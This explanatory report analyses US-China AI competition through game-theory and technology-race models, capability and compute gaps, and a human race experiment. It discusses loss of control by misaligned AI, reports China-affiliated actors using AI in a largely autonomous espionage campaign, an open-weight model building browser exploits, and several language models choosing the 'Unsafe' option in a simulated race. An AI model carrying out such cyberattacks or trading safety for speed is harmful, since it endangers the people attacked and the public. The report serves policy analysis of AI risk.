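# Government incentives on AI risk, and how states might move from racing to cooperation

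## What an AI race between states is, and who decides in it

An AI race between states is a competition in which the speed of one government's AI development gives the others a reason to speed up their own and spend less on safety. The main rivals in 2026 are the United States and China, whose leaders talk about both advantage and danger. In September 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins". Later that month, President Xi Jinping spoke in Washington of keeping AI "always under human control", as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

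Lauryn Williams and Kuhu Badgi describe a structural tension in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They write that the United States and China each want the best AI models in order to prevail over the other, but also fear the security threats those models could create. Whether evidence of danger can turn such rivals from racing to cooperation depends on how their leaders weigh that fear against the desire to prevail.

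### What the two states compete for, and what they control

States are racing for military, economic and intelligence advantages. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, judged in 2026 that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, although energy use and slow responses have kept armed forces from deploying them widely, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of the report. The report also describes an economic contest, in which some Chinese models sell for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones and are used in manufacturing, energy and car-making. American firms have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on developing more advanced models, while Chinese firms, short of the best chips, have released dozens of cheaper open models, according to the German broadcaster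 DW. In intelligence, a state whose models are better at finding software flaws can read more of its rival's secrets and protect more of its own.

Private companies build the models in both countries, so governments shape the race mainly through things the companies need. Chips matter most because advanced models require enormous amounts of computing power, or compute. The United States restricts sales of its best chips to China, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that these controls are primarily about access to advanced AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. Governments also grant or refuse export licences, buy AI for their own armies and agencies, and test models for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing in the United States, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain.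 Only governments can conduct diplomacy, and after the September summit the White House announced a US-China channel for talks on the risks and benefits of AI.

### Who bears the harm

AI can cause three kinds of harm that matter to this rivalry.

- **Misuse by third parties.** A criminal group or a terrorist cell uses a model to attack people in either country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacker could live anywhere, and so could the victims.
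- **Accidents and loss of control.** Nobody intends the harm. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside effective human direction in a way people cannot readily reverse. Analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed about how likely a catastrophe of this sort is, but an extinction event would devastate China and the United States alike.
- **Deliberate harm by one state to the other.** Espionage, sabotage and military attack belong here. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic disclosed a largely autonomous espionage campaign, in which China-affiliated actors used AI against 30 organisations. After meeting Xi in May 2026, Trump said of cyberattacks, "what they do, we do too", as CSIS recount.

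Rival governments share an interest in preventing AI misuse and loss of control, because neither gains from a catastrophe in the other's country that could spread to its own. Each therefore has a reason to want the other's safety work to succeed. When the risk is that one state will deliberately use AI to harm the other, the capability one government fears is the capability its rival wants. Rivals can still bargain over weapons, as Washington and Moscow did, but each has to give up something it values in return for a similar concession.

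The kinds of risk are hard to separate in practice. An open-weight model that is good at breaking into software is dangerous in the hands of criminals, but intelligence agencies want the same capability. A government may therefore refuse a limit that would protect it from third parties because the limit would also restrict its own spies.

### Two games with different endings

In a simple game-theory model, each of two governments can either race or restrain itself, meaning that it holds AI development to a speed that safety work can match. A government's *best reply* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. An outcome is *stable*, or a Nash equilibrium, when each government's choice is a best reply to the other's, so that neither gains by changing course alone.

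In the tables below, 4 is the best result and 1 is the worst. The first number in each cell is the American payoff, and the second is the Chinese payoff.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

**Trust dilemma**

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
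| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China's payoffs are the same. The only stable outcome is that both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

The trust dilemma, also known as the stag hunt or assurance game, differs only in that each side prefers mutual restraint to winning a race against a rival who holds back. Mutual restraint is then stable, but so is a mutual race, because restraint is a bad response to a rival who is racing.

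Reassurance can end a race that is a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, it achieves nothing unless the payoffs change too. To see why, let *p* be Washington's estimate of the probability that Beijing will restrain itself, and treat the numbers in the tables as amounts, not just ranks. In the trust dilemma, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so restraint is better once *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point at every value of *p*.

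In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) used both games to ask when states cooperate. He concluded that cooperation becomes more likely if states gain more from mutual restraint, lose less from being exploited, gain less from exploiting the other side, lose more from a mutual race, or expect each other to cooperate. Players who meet repeatedly with no fixed end also have reasons to cooperate, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Fear of an AI catastrophe increases the losses a government expects from a mutual race.

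*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article, argues that both games are usually inadequate models of international cooperation and that a security dilemma need not have the effects scholars ascribe to it. The tables do leave out a lot: the two sides are unequal, they can watch each other and adjust, and they can race to different degrees. The tables are mainly useful for distinguishing a race that the players want to win from one they would rather not be in.

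### The security dilemma

Two states can end up racing even when neither wants to attack. Jervis defines the security dilemma as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to keep shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also raid other states' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet, Britain saw it as a threat.

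The US government can likewise see chip controls as protecting a lead that keeps Americans safe, while the Chinese government has reason to see them as an attempt to hold China down. Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the controls speed up China's drive to make its own chips.

Officials may also fail to see restraint as an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It ranked the outcomes if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, and it recommended building. It left out the case in which neither built.

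Jervis thought that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. American opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued that the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead. In the trust dilemma above, if the exploited side's payoff rises from 1 to 1.5, the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint before holding back itself falls from one half to one third. But a margin that comes from overwhelming power frightens other states, which have little hold over the strong one and so arm themselves. The size of the American lead in AI therefore affects both sides' willingness to hold back.

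### How far ahead the United States is

The capability gap is how far the frontrunner, currently the United States, leads the laggard, China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many tests into one index of model capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind.

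In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It finished above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking of text models and cost 40% less, and Axios ran the story as *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By then, Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's flagship. Government testers found a much wider gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks built around known browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on 20.

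Estimates from the autumn still disagree, partly because they measure different things. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from Chinese state media, gives a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the top closed ones in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months as export controls take effect and American firms crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a rival's outputs. Both kinds of estimate can be right, because the last few points on a test may take months to gain. For released models, four to nine months is a reasonable range for late 2026, though companies may hold stronger models back.

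The American lead in computing capacity is far larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the campus's computing power at about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to work out how much power the buildings could use,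 and estimated from Huawei's chip sales which chips were inside. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

Chinese models are thus months behind on a small fraction of the hardware, which suggests that ideas and model outputs cross borders more easily than chips do. The hardware gap also depends on political decisions. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the export controls, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

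### Who decides

No single office on either side decides whether to race. The table lists the main ones.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Top leadership** | The president, with the National Security Council staff | Xi Jinping, who leads both party and state; the premier heads the government |
| **Commerce and trade** | Commerce Department (chip export licences, model testing); US Trade Representative | Ministry of Commerce (export controls, trade talks) |
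| **Finance** | Treasury (rules on American investment in Chinese AI and chips) | Ministry of Finance (a major shareholder in the state chip fund) |
| **Security agencies** | National Security Agency; Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Ministry of State Security; Cyberspace Administration, which also regulates public AI services |
| **Military** | The Pentagon | People's Liberation Army, under the Central Military Commission |
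| **Party or legislature** | Congress (laws and budgets) | Politburo Standing Committee; Central Science and Technology Commission |

A single decision can involve several actors, as the case of Nvidia's H200 chip shows. In December 2025 Trump signalled that Nvidia could sell the chip to China. The Commerce Department had to put that into effect, and it reportedly licensed sales to some Chinese firms. Yet by late May 2026, reportedly, no H200 had reached China, because the Chinese Communist Party had restricted purchases, according to CSIS.

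Offices within one government also want different things. In the same month as the H200 announcement, the Trump administration shelved plans to sanction China for Salt Typhoon, a vast intrusion into American telephone networks, because officials feared that sanctions would damage a trade deal. Company heads don't make these decisions, but they have access to the officials who do. Huang, for example, joined the president's delegation to Beijing at the last minute, boarding in Alaska.

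## Why rivals in a race spend too little on safety

A government in an AI race has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Testing a model and building safeguards around it take time, staff and computing power that could go into making the next model stronger. In formal models of technology races, each side chooses how careful to be as well as whether to race. These models explain why rivals who all fear a disaster still take less care than any of them would like.

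### The founding model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because only the winner switches on an AI.

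A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much better it is for the team to win safely than for the rival to do so. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random draw between 0 and *μ*. A weak team can win by neglecting safety if *μ* is small, but when *μ* is large, capability usually decides the race and neglecting safety helps little.

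Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the team gains *ε* × *es*/*μ*. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk of disaster, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

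When two teams race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team wins half the time and half of its wins are safe, so its average payoff is 0.25. If both chose total safety, each would still win half the time, and its average payoff would be 0.5. Cutting corners gives neither team an advantage, because both do it. But if only one team chose total safety, it would win just one race in eight, and its average payoff would be 0.125. Both teams therefore spend too little on safety by their own standards, and neither can fix the problem by itself.

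### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know more. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team could match the leader's score only by cutting its own safety so far that winning would be no better for it than letting the leader win. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

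Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, lowering enmity never makes the race more dangerous. Adding teams usually does, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. At *μ* = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

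Ignorance of where they stand never makes a race between teams more dangerous, because it leaves them little reason to skimp on safety. When each team knows only its own strength, the weak ones skimp. Once teams can also see each other's strength, the danger comes from close races, in which the leader dare not slow down. Knowing more about a rival can therefore raise the risk, but it doesn't always. With two teams, enmity 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own strength and 67% when it also knows its rival's.

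### When knowing the rival's strength helps

In the founding model the team with the highest score always wins. Real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model but give the state with the lower score some chance of winning. If *k* is capability minus safety, state 1 wins with probability

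exp(*m k*₁) / [exp(*m k*₁) + exp(*m k*₂)]

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a small lead turns into victory. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. Races usually become more dangerous as decisiveness rises, because cutting safety then does more to raise a state's chance of winning.

Whether openness is dangerous also depends on how decisive the race is. Two states that can see each other's capability may feel less pressure if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge became the riskier condition once *m* passed 6.

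Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with four historical cases, which they sort by how much risk the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | South African nuclear programme: low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles: high risk |
| **Capabilities known** | Space race: high risk | Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

The missile race shows the danger of secrecy. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States built as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 by 1965. Openness is also dangerous in a close race, as *Sputnik* shows. Eisenhower had given little priority to the speed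 of the American satellite programme until the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

Four cases picked to illustrate a model can't confirm it, and South Africa fits its category only loosely because it was never close to the superpowers. The early history of the atomic bomb better supports the point about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It spent heavily, and the programme's total cost reached 0.4% of GDP by 1944.

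The AI race between the United States and China in 2026 looks more like the space race than the missile race, because anybody can test released models. Those tests put the best Chinese models months behind the best American ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat fast, predictable progress as a sign that states believe a race is decisive, and AI progress is fast. If they are right, accurate information about a small gap could make both governments less careful. Each government still has to guess about models that companies hold back, as the United States did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s.

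### Safer technology, harder racing

Better safety research can fail to make a race safer if rivals respond by taking bigger risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge of a technology grows over time, partly by luck, through three levels. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the third level can deploy safely. A disaster reduces both states' payoffs by 1, losing the race reduces a state's payoff by *e*, and winning leaves it unchanged.

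In one example, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it. If the powerful version's risk is above about 20%, neither state uses it before mastering the technology. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind doesn't use it, but both states do if they draw level. Below that range, both states use it at every stage.

The effect, which economists call risk compensation, is large. Suppose two states are level, one step short of mastery, with the example's other settings unchanged. If research cuts the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 19%, both states switch to it, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 9% to about 20%. The powerful version's risk would have to fall to about 8% for the race to be as safe as it was before the research.

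Risk compensation matters less when enmity is high. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already, so making it safer is more likely to simply reduce the risk. Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful, but they suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until they have cut the risk substantially, or should work on making a less powerful version safe so that states choose it instead. They give the example of autonomous weapons, where major militaries had held back from fully autonomous robots for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement could persuade those militaries to use them while serious risks remained.

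In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a larger lead is always safer when everyone's capability is public. Stafford and colleagues find that it depends on how far behind the rival is and how hostile it is. A rival that is far behind gives up, while one that is level can wait and hope to win safely. The most dangerous rival is hostile and behind, but still able to win by cutting corners on safety, and the frontrunner may then take more risks to finish first. China may be in that position in 2026, since its models are capable but months behind. If so, export controls that keep it slightly behind could raise the danger, while controls that leave it too far behind to compete could lower it. Stafford and colleagues warn against trying to control the gap on the basis of their model. They think reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never lowers the risk in their results.

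### Why a lone pause loses

So far a state suffers from its rival's progress only if the rival wins. Governments may also care about relative power at every point along the way. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write a state's payoff as

*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψ m*ⱼ

Here *m*ᵢ is the state's own capability, *m*ⱼ is its rival's, and *ψ* (psi) is a rivalry coefficient, which measures how much each unit of the rival's capability hurts. (This *m* has nothing to do with decisiveness.)

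Suppose both states start with a capability of 10, a year of racing adds 2, and *ψ* is 1.5. These are the payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | −5 | −8 |
| **State races** | −3 | −6 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma. If both states pause, each gets a payoff of −5. If only one pauses, it gets −8 and its rival gets −3. Racing adds 2 to a state's payoff whatever its rival does. Catalini and colleagues conclude that safety falls to the minimum viable level.

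The rivalry coefficient *ψ* affects whether the two states would want a deal, but not whether either one races, because neither can change the *ψ m*ⱼ term on its own. When *ψ* is below 1, each state gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, so under the formula they have no reason to stop. At exactly 1, the gains and losses cancel out. Above 1, the race leaves both worse off.

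Fear of a shared disaster may not persuade a state to pause alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk: The Suicide Region* (2025) models two rivals who each choose when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize, but a misaligned system harms both equally. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the risk of that harm whether it leads or follows, so the risk gives it no reason to wait. Both therefore deploy early, even though the expected result is negative.

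All of this assumes that the rival's choice stays the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that, arguing that an opponent is substantially less likely to race if the other side refrains, and that a government that believes in a race can start one. The paper also cites 2025 research that found no good evidence, in rhetoric or investment, that China was racing to AGI. Under the relative-gains formula, a pause lowers a state's payoff by 2 but prevents a loss of 2*ψ* whenever it stops the rival from racing. With *ψ* at 1.5, pausing alone is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability that the rival races by more than two-thirds. A rival that cannot be sure the pause is real is unlikely to respond that strongly.

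### What people do in a model race

Governments' responses are hard to study, but researchers can watch people play a simplified AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online research platform. Of these, 340 finished and 338 entered the main analysis. Their average age was 28.5, 44% were South African and 11% were Polish, so they weren't mainly students of one university.

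Each participant played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split the 100 points if they tied.

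Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything. The risk equalled the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table compares what people did from the second round on with what two players would expect to earn in a nine-round race, the average length under these rules.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Payoff if both always play Safe | Payoff if both always play Unsafe |
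|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

At the highest risk, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who were always careful would have earned almost nine times as much as two who never were. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that a 90% maximum would make people safer than a 60% one, but it made no measurable difference. The 10% group, which they added later, played Unsafe more, by about a third of a standard deviation. Players' taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict how often they played Unsafe.

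Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had done so on the previous move, with odds 1.8 to 2.4 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means a probability of about 65% to 70%. Some of this difference may reflect pairs who were reckless from the start. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows each pair its own baseline, the effect is about half as large and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057).

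The evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. That result isn't significant when first-round choices are left out. Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were ahead. Both findings also come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. The experiment is good evidence that people in a race copy each other's risk-taking, but only suggestive evidence that falling behind makes them take more risks.

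Language models play the game very differently from one another. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave it to seven of them in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three of Google's Gemini models between 73% and 83%. People chose it 56% of the time. The models' rates may not measure caution. The one model that the researchers audited closely, the small Qwen2.5-7B, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

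### From players and firms to states

Participants in the experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5, and they played one short race against a stranger they couldn't talk to. Governments deal with each other for decades, can bargain, and can punish a rival through trade or diplomacy. A setback in the experiment also affected only the player who suffered it, so a player who lost the race kept the points from each round. The experiment tests whether people will risk their own earnings to keep up, but it can't show whether fear of a catastrophe that harms both sides would hold them back.

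Sharing the danger could make states even less careful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled a race in which the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's, both sides cut safety further. Caution slows down the state that takes it, while its rival gets part of the benefit. This version fits AI better than the founding model, which assumes a single moment of victory, because both countries are already deploying risky systems and neither has won.

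The paper also considers whether each rival is a democracy or an autocracy. It infers from democracies' greater care over military casualties that they mind disasters more than autocracies do. If so, a democracy will be more careful when racing another democracy than when racing an autocracy. Extending this to AI accidents is a guess.

Research on races between companies applies only partly to races between states. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to favour speed, which raises the risk. In a large enough market, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Consolidation, limits on resources and binding commitments can help in some circumstances. A government can impose all of these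 on its own companies, but no authority can impose them on the United States and China. However, if each country has several AI companies, either government could reduce the number of competitors at home without the other's agreement.

The closest evidence about states is historical. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues showed that this was improbable, but some of them remained uneasy until the first test in 1945, which went ahead partly because Washington feared a German bomb. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The experiment showed the same pattern with far lower stakes. But the programme kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, so a rival's progress can't have been the only motive. Some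 states that could race also choose not to. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but didn't build them.

States seem to take risks because they believe a rival is close or ahead, as the models and the experiment would suggest. But we can't tell from percentages produced by a formula or an online game how much safety the United States or China would give up.

### What the founding model leaves out

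In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster scores 0 and a safe victory scores 1, so all a team loses in a disaster is the value of winning. The model leaves out what a state has before the race begins, such as its people, economy and government, all of which a catastrophe could destroy. One could represent a worse disaster by lowering *e*, the enmity between teams, since losing to a rival looks mild beside extinction. The teams would then take more care, but one of them would still build the AI, because the model doesn't include the option that nobody builds it.

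In their model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow states to pause and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win. They argue that without the second change, a model treats loss of control as no worse than living under the rival's supremacy.

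## How a higher perceived cost of catastrophe changes the game

If two governments fear an AI catastrophe enough, each does better by holding back as long as the other does too, which turns the prisoner's dilemma between them into a trust dilemma. The argument that evidence of danger could end an AI race this way has four premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Leaders act on their own estimates of the payoffs. What presidents, ministers and security officials personally gain or lose bears on this, since caution can serve a country and still end a career.
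2. Credible examples of danger raise the estimated cost of a catastrophe. The evidence is how governments reacted to earlier accidents and near misses, and to the AI incidents of 2026.
3. Once that cost passes a threshold, mutual restraint is stable. Formal models can show when this holds.
4. Rivals who are already racing can reach mutual restraint. That depends on whether they can check each other's behaviour and on what they can agree to.

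The argument fails if any of these is false. Fear of catastrophe won't change what a state does if its decision-makers don't share that fear, and rivals can't benefit from a stable outcome they have no way to reach.

### A model in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat

Roussel and colleagues model two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental work. Each state either races or pauses. The outcome depends on five numbers:

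- *Δ* is the capability gap, which combines research progress, computing power and economic size.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. It plays the same part as enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' founding model.
- *C* is the cost of a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*.
- *s* is the safety level, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe.
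- *σ* (sigma) is uncertainty, or how loosely capability determines who wins. It is the inverse of the decisiveness of a race, so a *σ* of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

State *i*'s expected payoff against state *j* is

*EU*ᵢ = P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

The chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. If *d*ᵢ is state *i*'s lead (a negative number for the laggard), then

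P(*i* wins) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*d*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ)/*σ*])

Racing against a rival who pauses therefore has the same effect on a state's chances as adding 0.15 to its capability.

Two thresholds follow for each state. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, let *s* be the safety level of a state that races, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/*σ*. A state does better by pausing if its rival pauses when

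*C* ≥ *qW*[1 − exp(−*B*)]/(1 − *s*) − 1

It does better by pausing even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ *qWs*[exp(*B*) − 1]/(1 − *s*) − 1

Roussel and colleagues call the first of these the cooperation threshold and the second the unilateral break threshold. Together they produce four possible worlds.

| World | Stable outcome | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | One state would pause in any case, and the other pauses in response |
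| Trust | Both pause, or both race | Each state copies what it expects the other to do |
| Subversion | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | The frontrunner would pause in any case, and the laggard would race in any case |
| Preemption | Both race | One state would race in any case, and the other races in response |

### Two equal rivals

Suppose the states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, but each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). When *C* is above about 1.6, that payoff is less than 0.5, so neither state gains by breaking a mutual pause.

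Pausing alone is much harder to justify. A state that pauses while its rival races wins only 18% of the time, and it reduces the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the racing rival usually wins. Pausing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when *C* is above about 8.9.

The payoffs at three different costs show the game changing:

| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | Race while rival pauses | Pause while rival races | Both race | Game |
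|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Trust dilemma |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always better |

When the perceived cost of catastrophe is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state needs some confidence that the other will pause before it pauses itself. By the same formula, a state that puts the cost at 2 should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79% likely to do so. This threshold falls to 48% at a cost of 3 and 20% at a cost of 5. A higher cost therefore makes restraint stable and also makes the move from racing to restraint less risky, so governments that are more worried about catastrophe could manage with weaker proof of each other's behaviour.

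Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. With *W* at 0.7, a mutual pause is stable when the cost of catastrophe is above about 0.8, and pausing alone is worthwhile above about 5.9. The thresholds also fall if the race is less predictable, because cutting corners then does less to raise a state's chance of winning. With *W* back at 1 and *σ* at 0.2, they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

### When one state is ahead

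If the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1, it wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. Since it will probably win anyway, it has little to gain from cutting corners, so once *C* is above about 1.4, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard pauses only when *C* is above about 3.6, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

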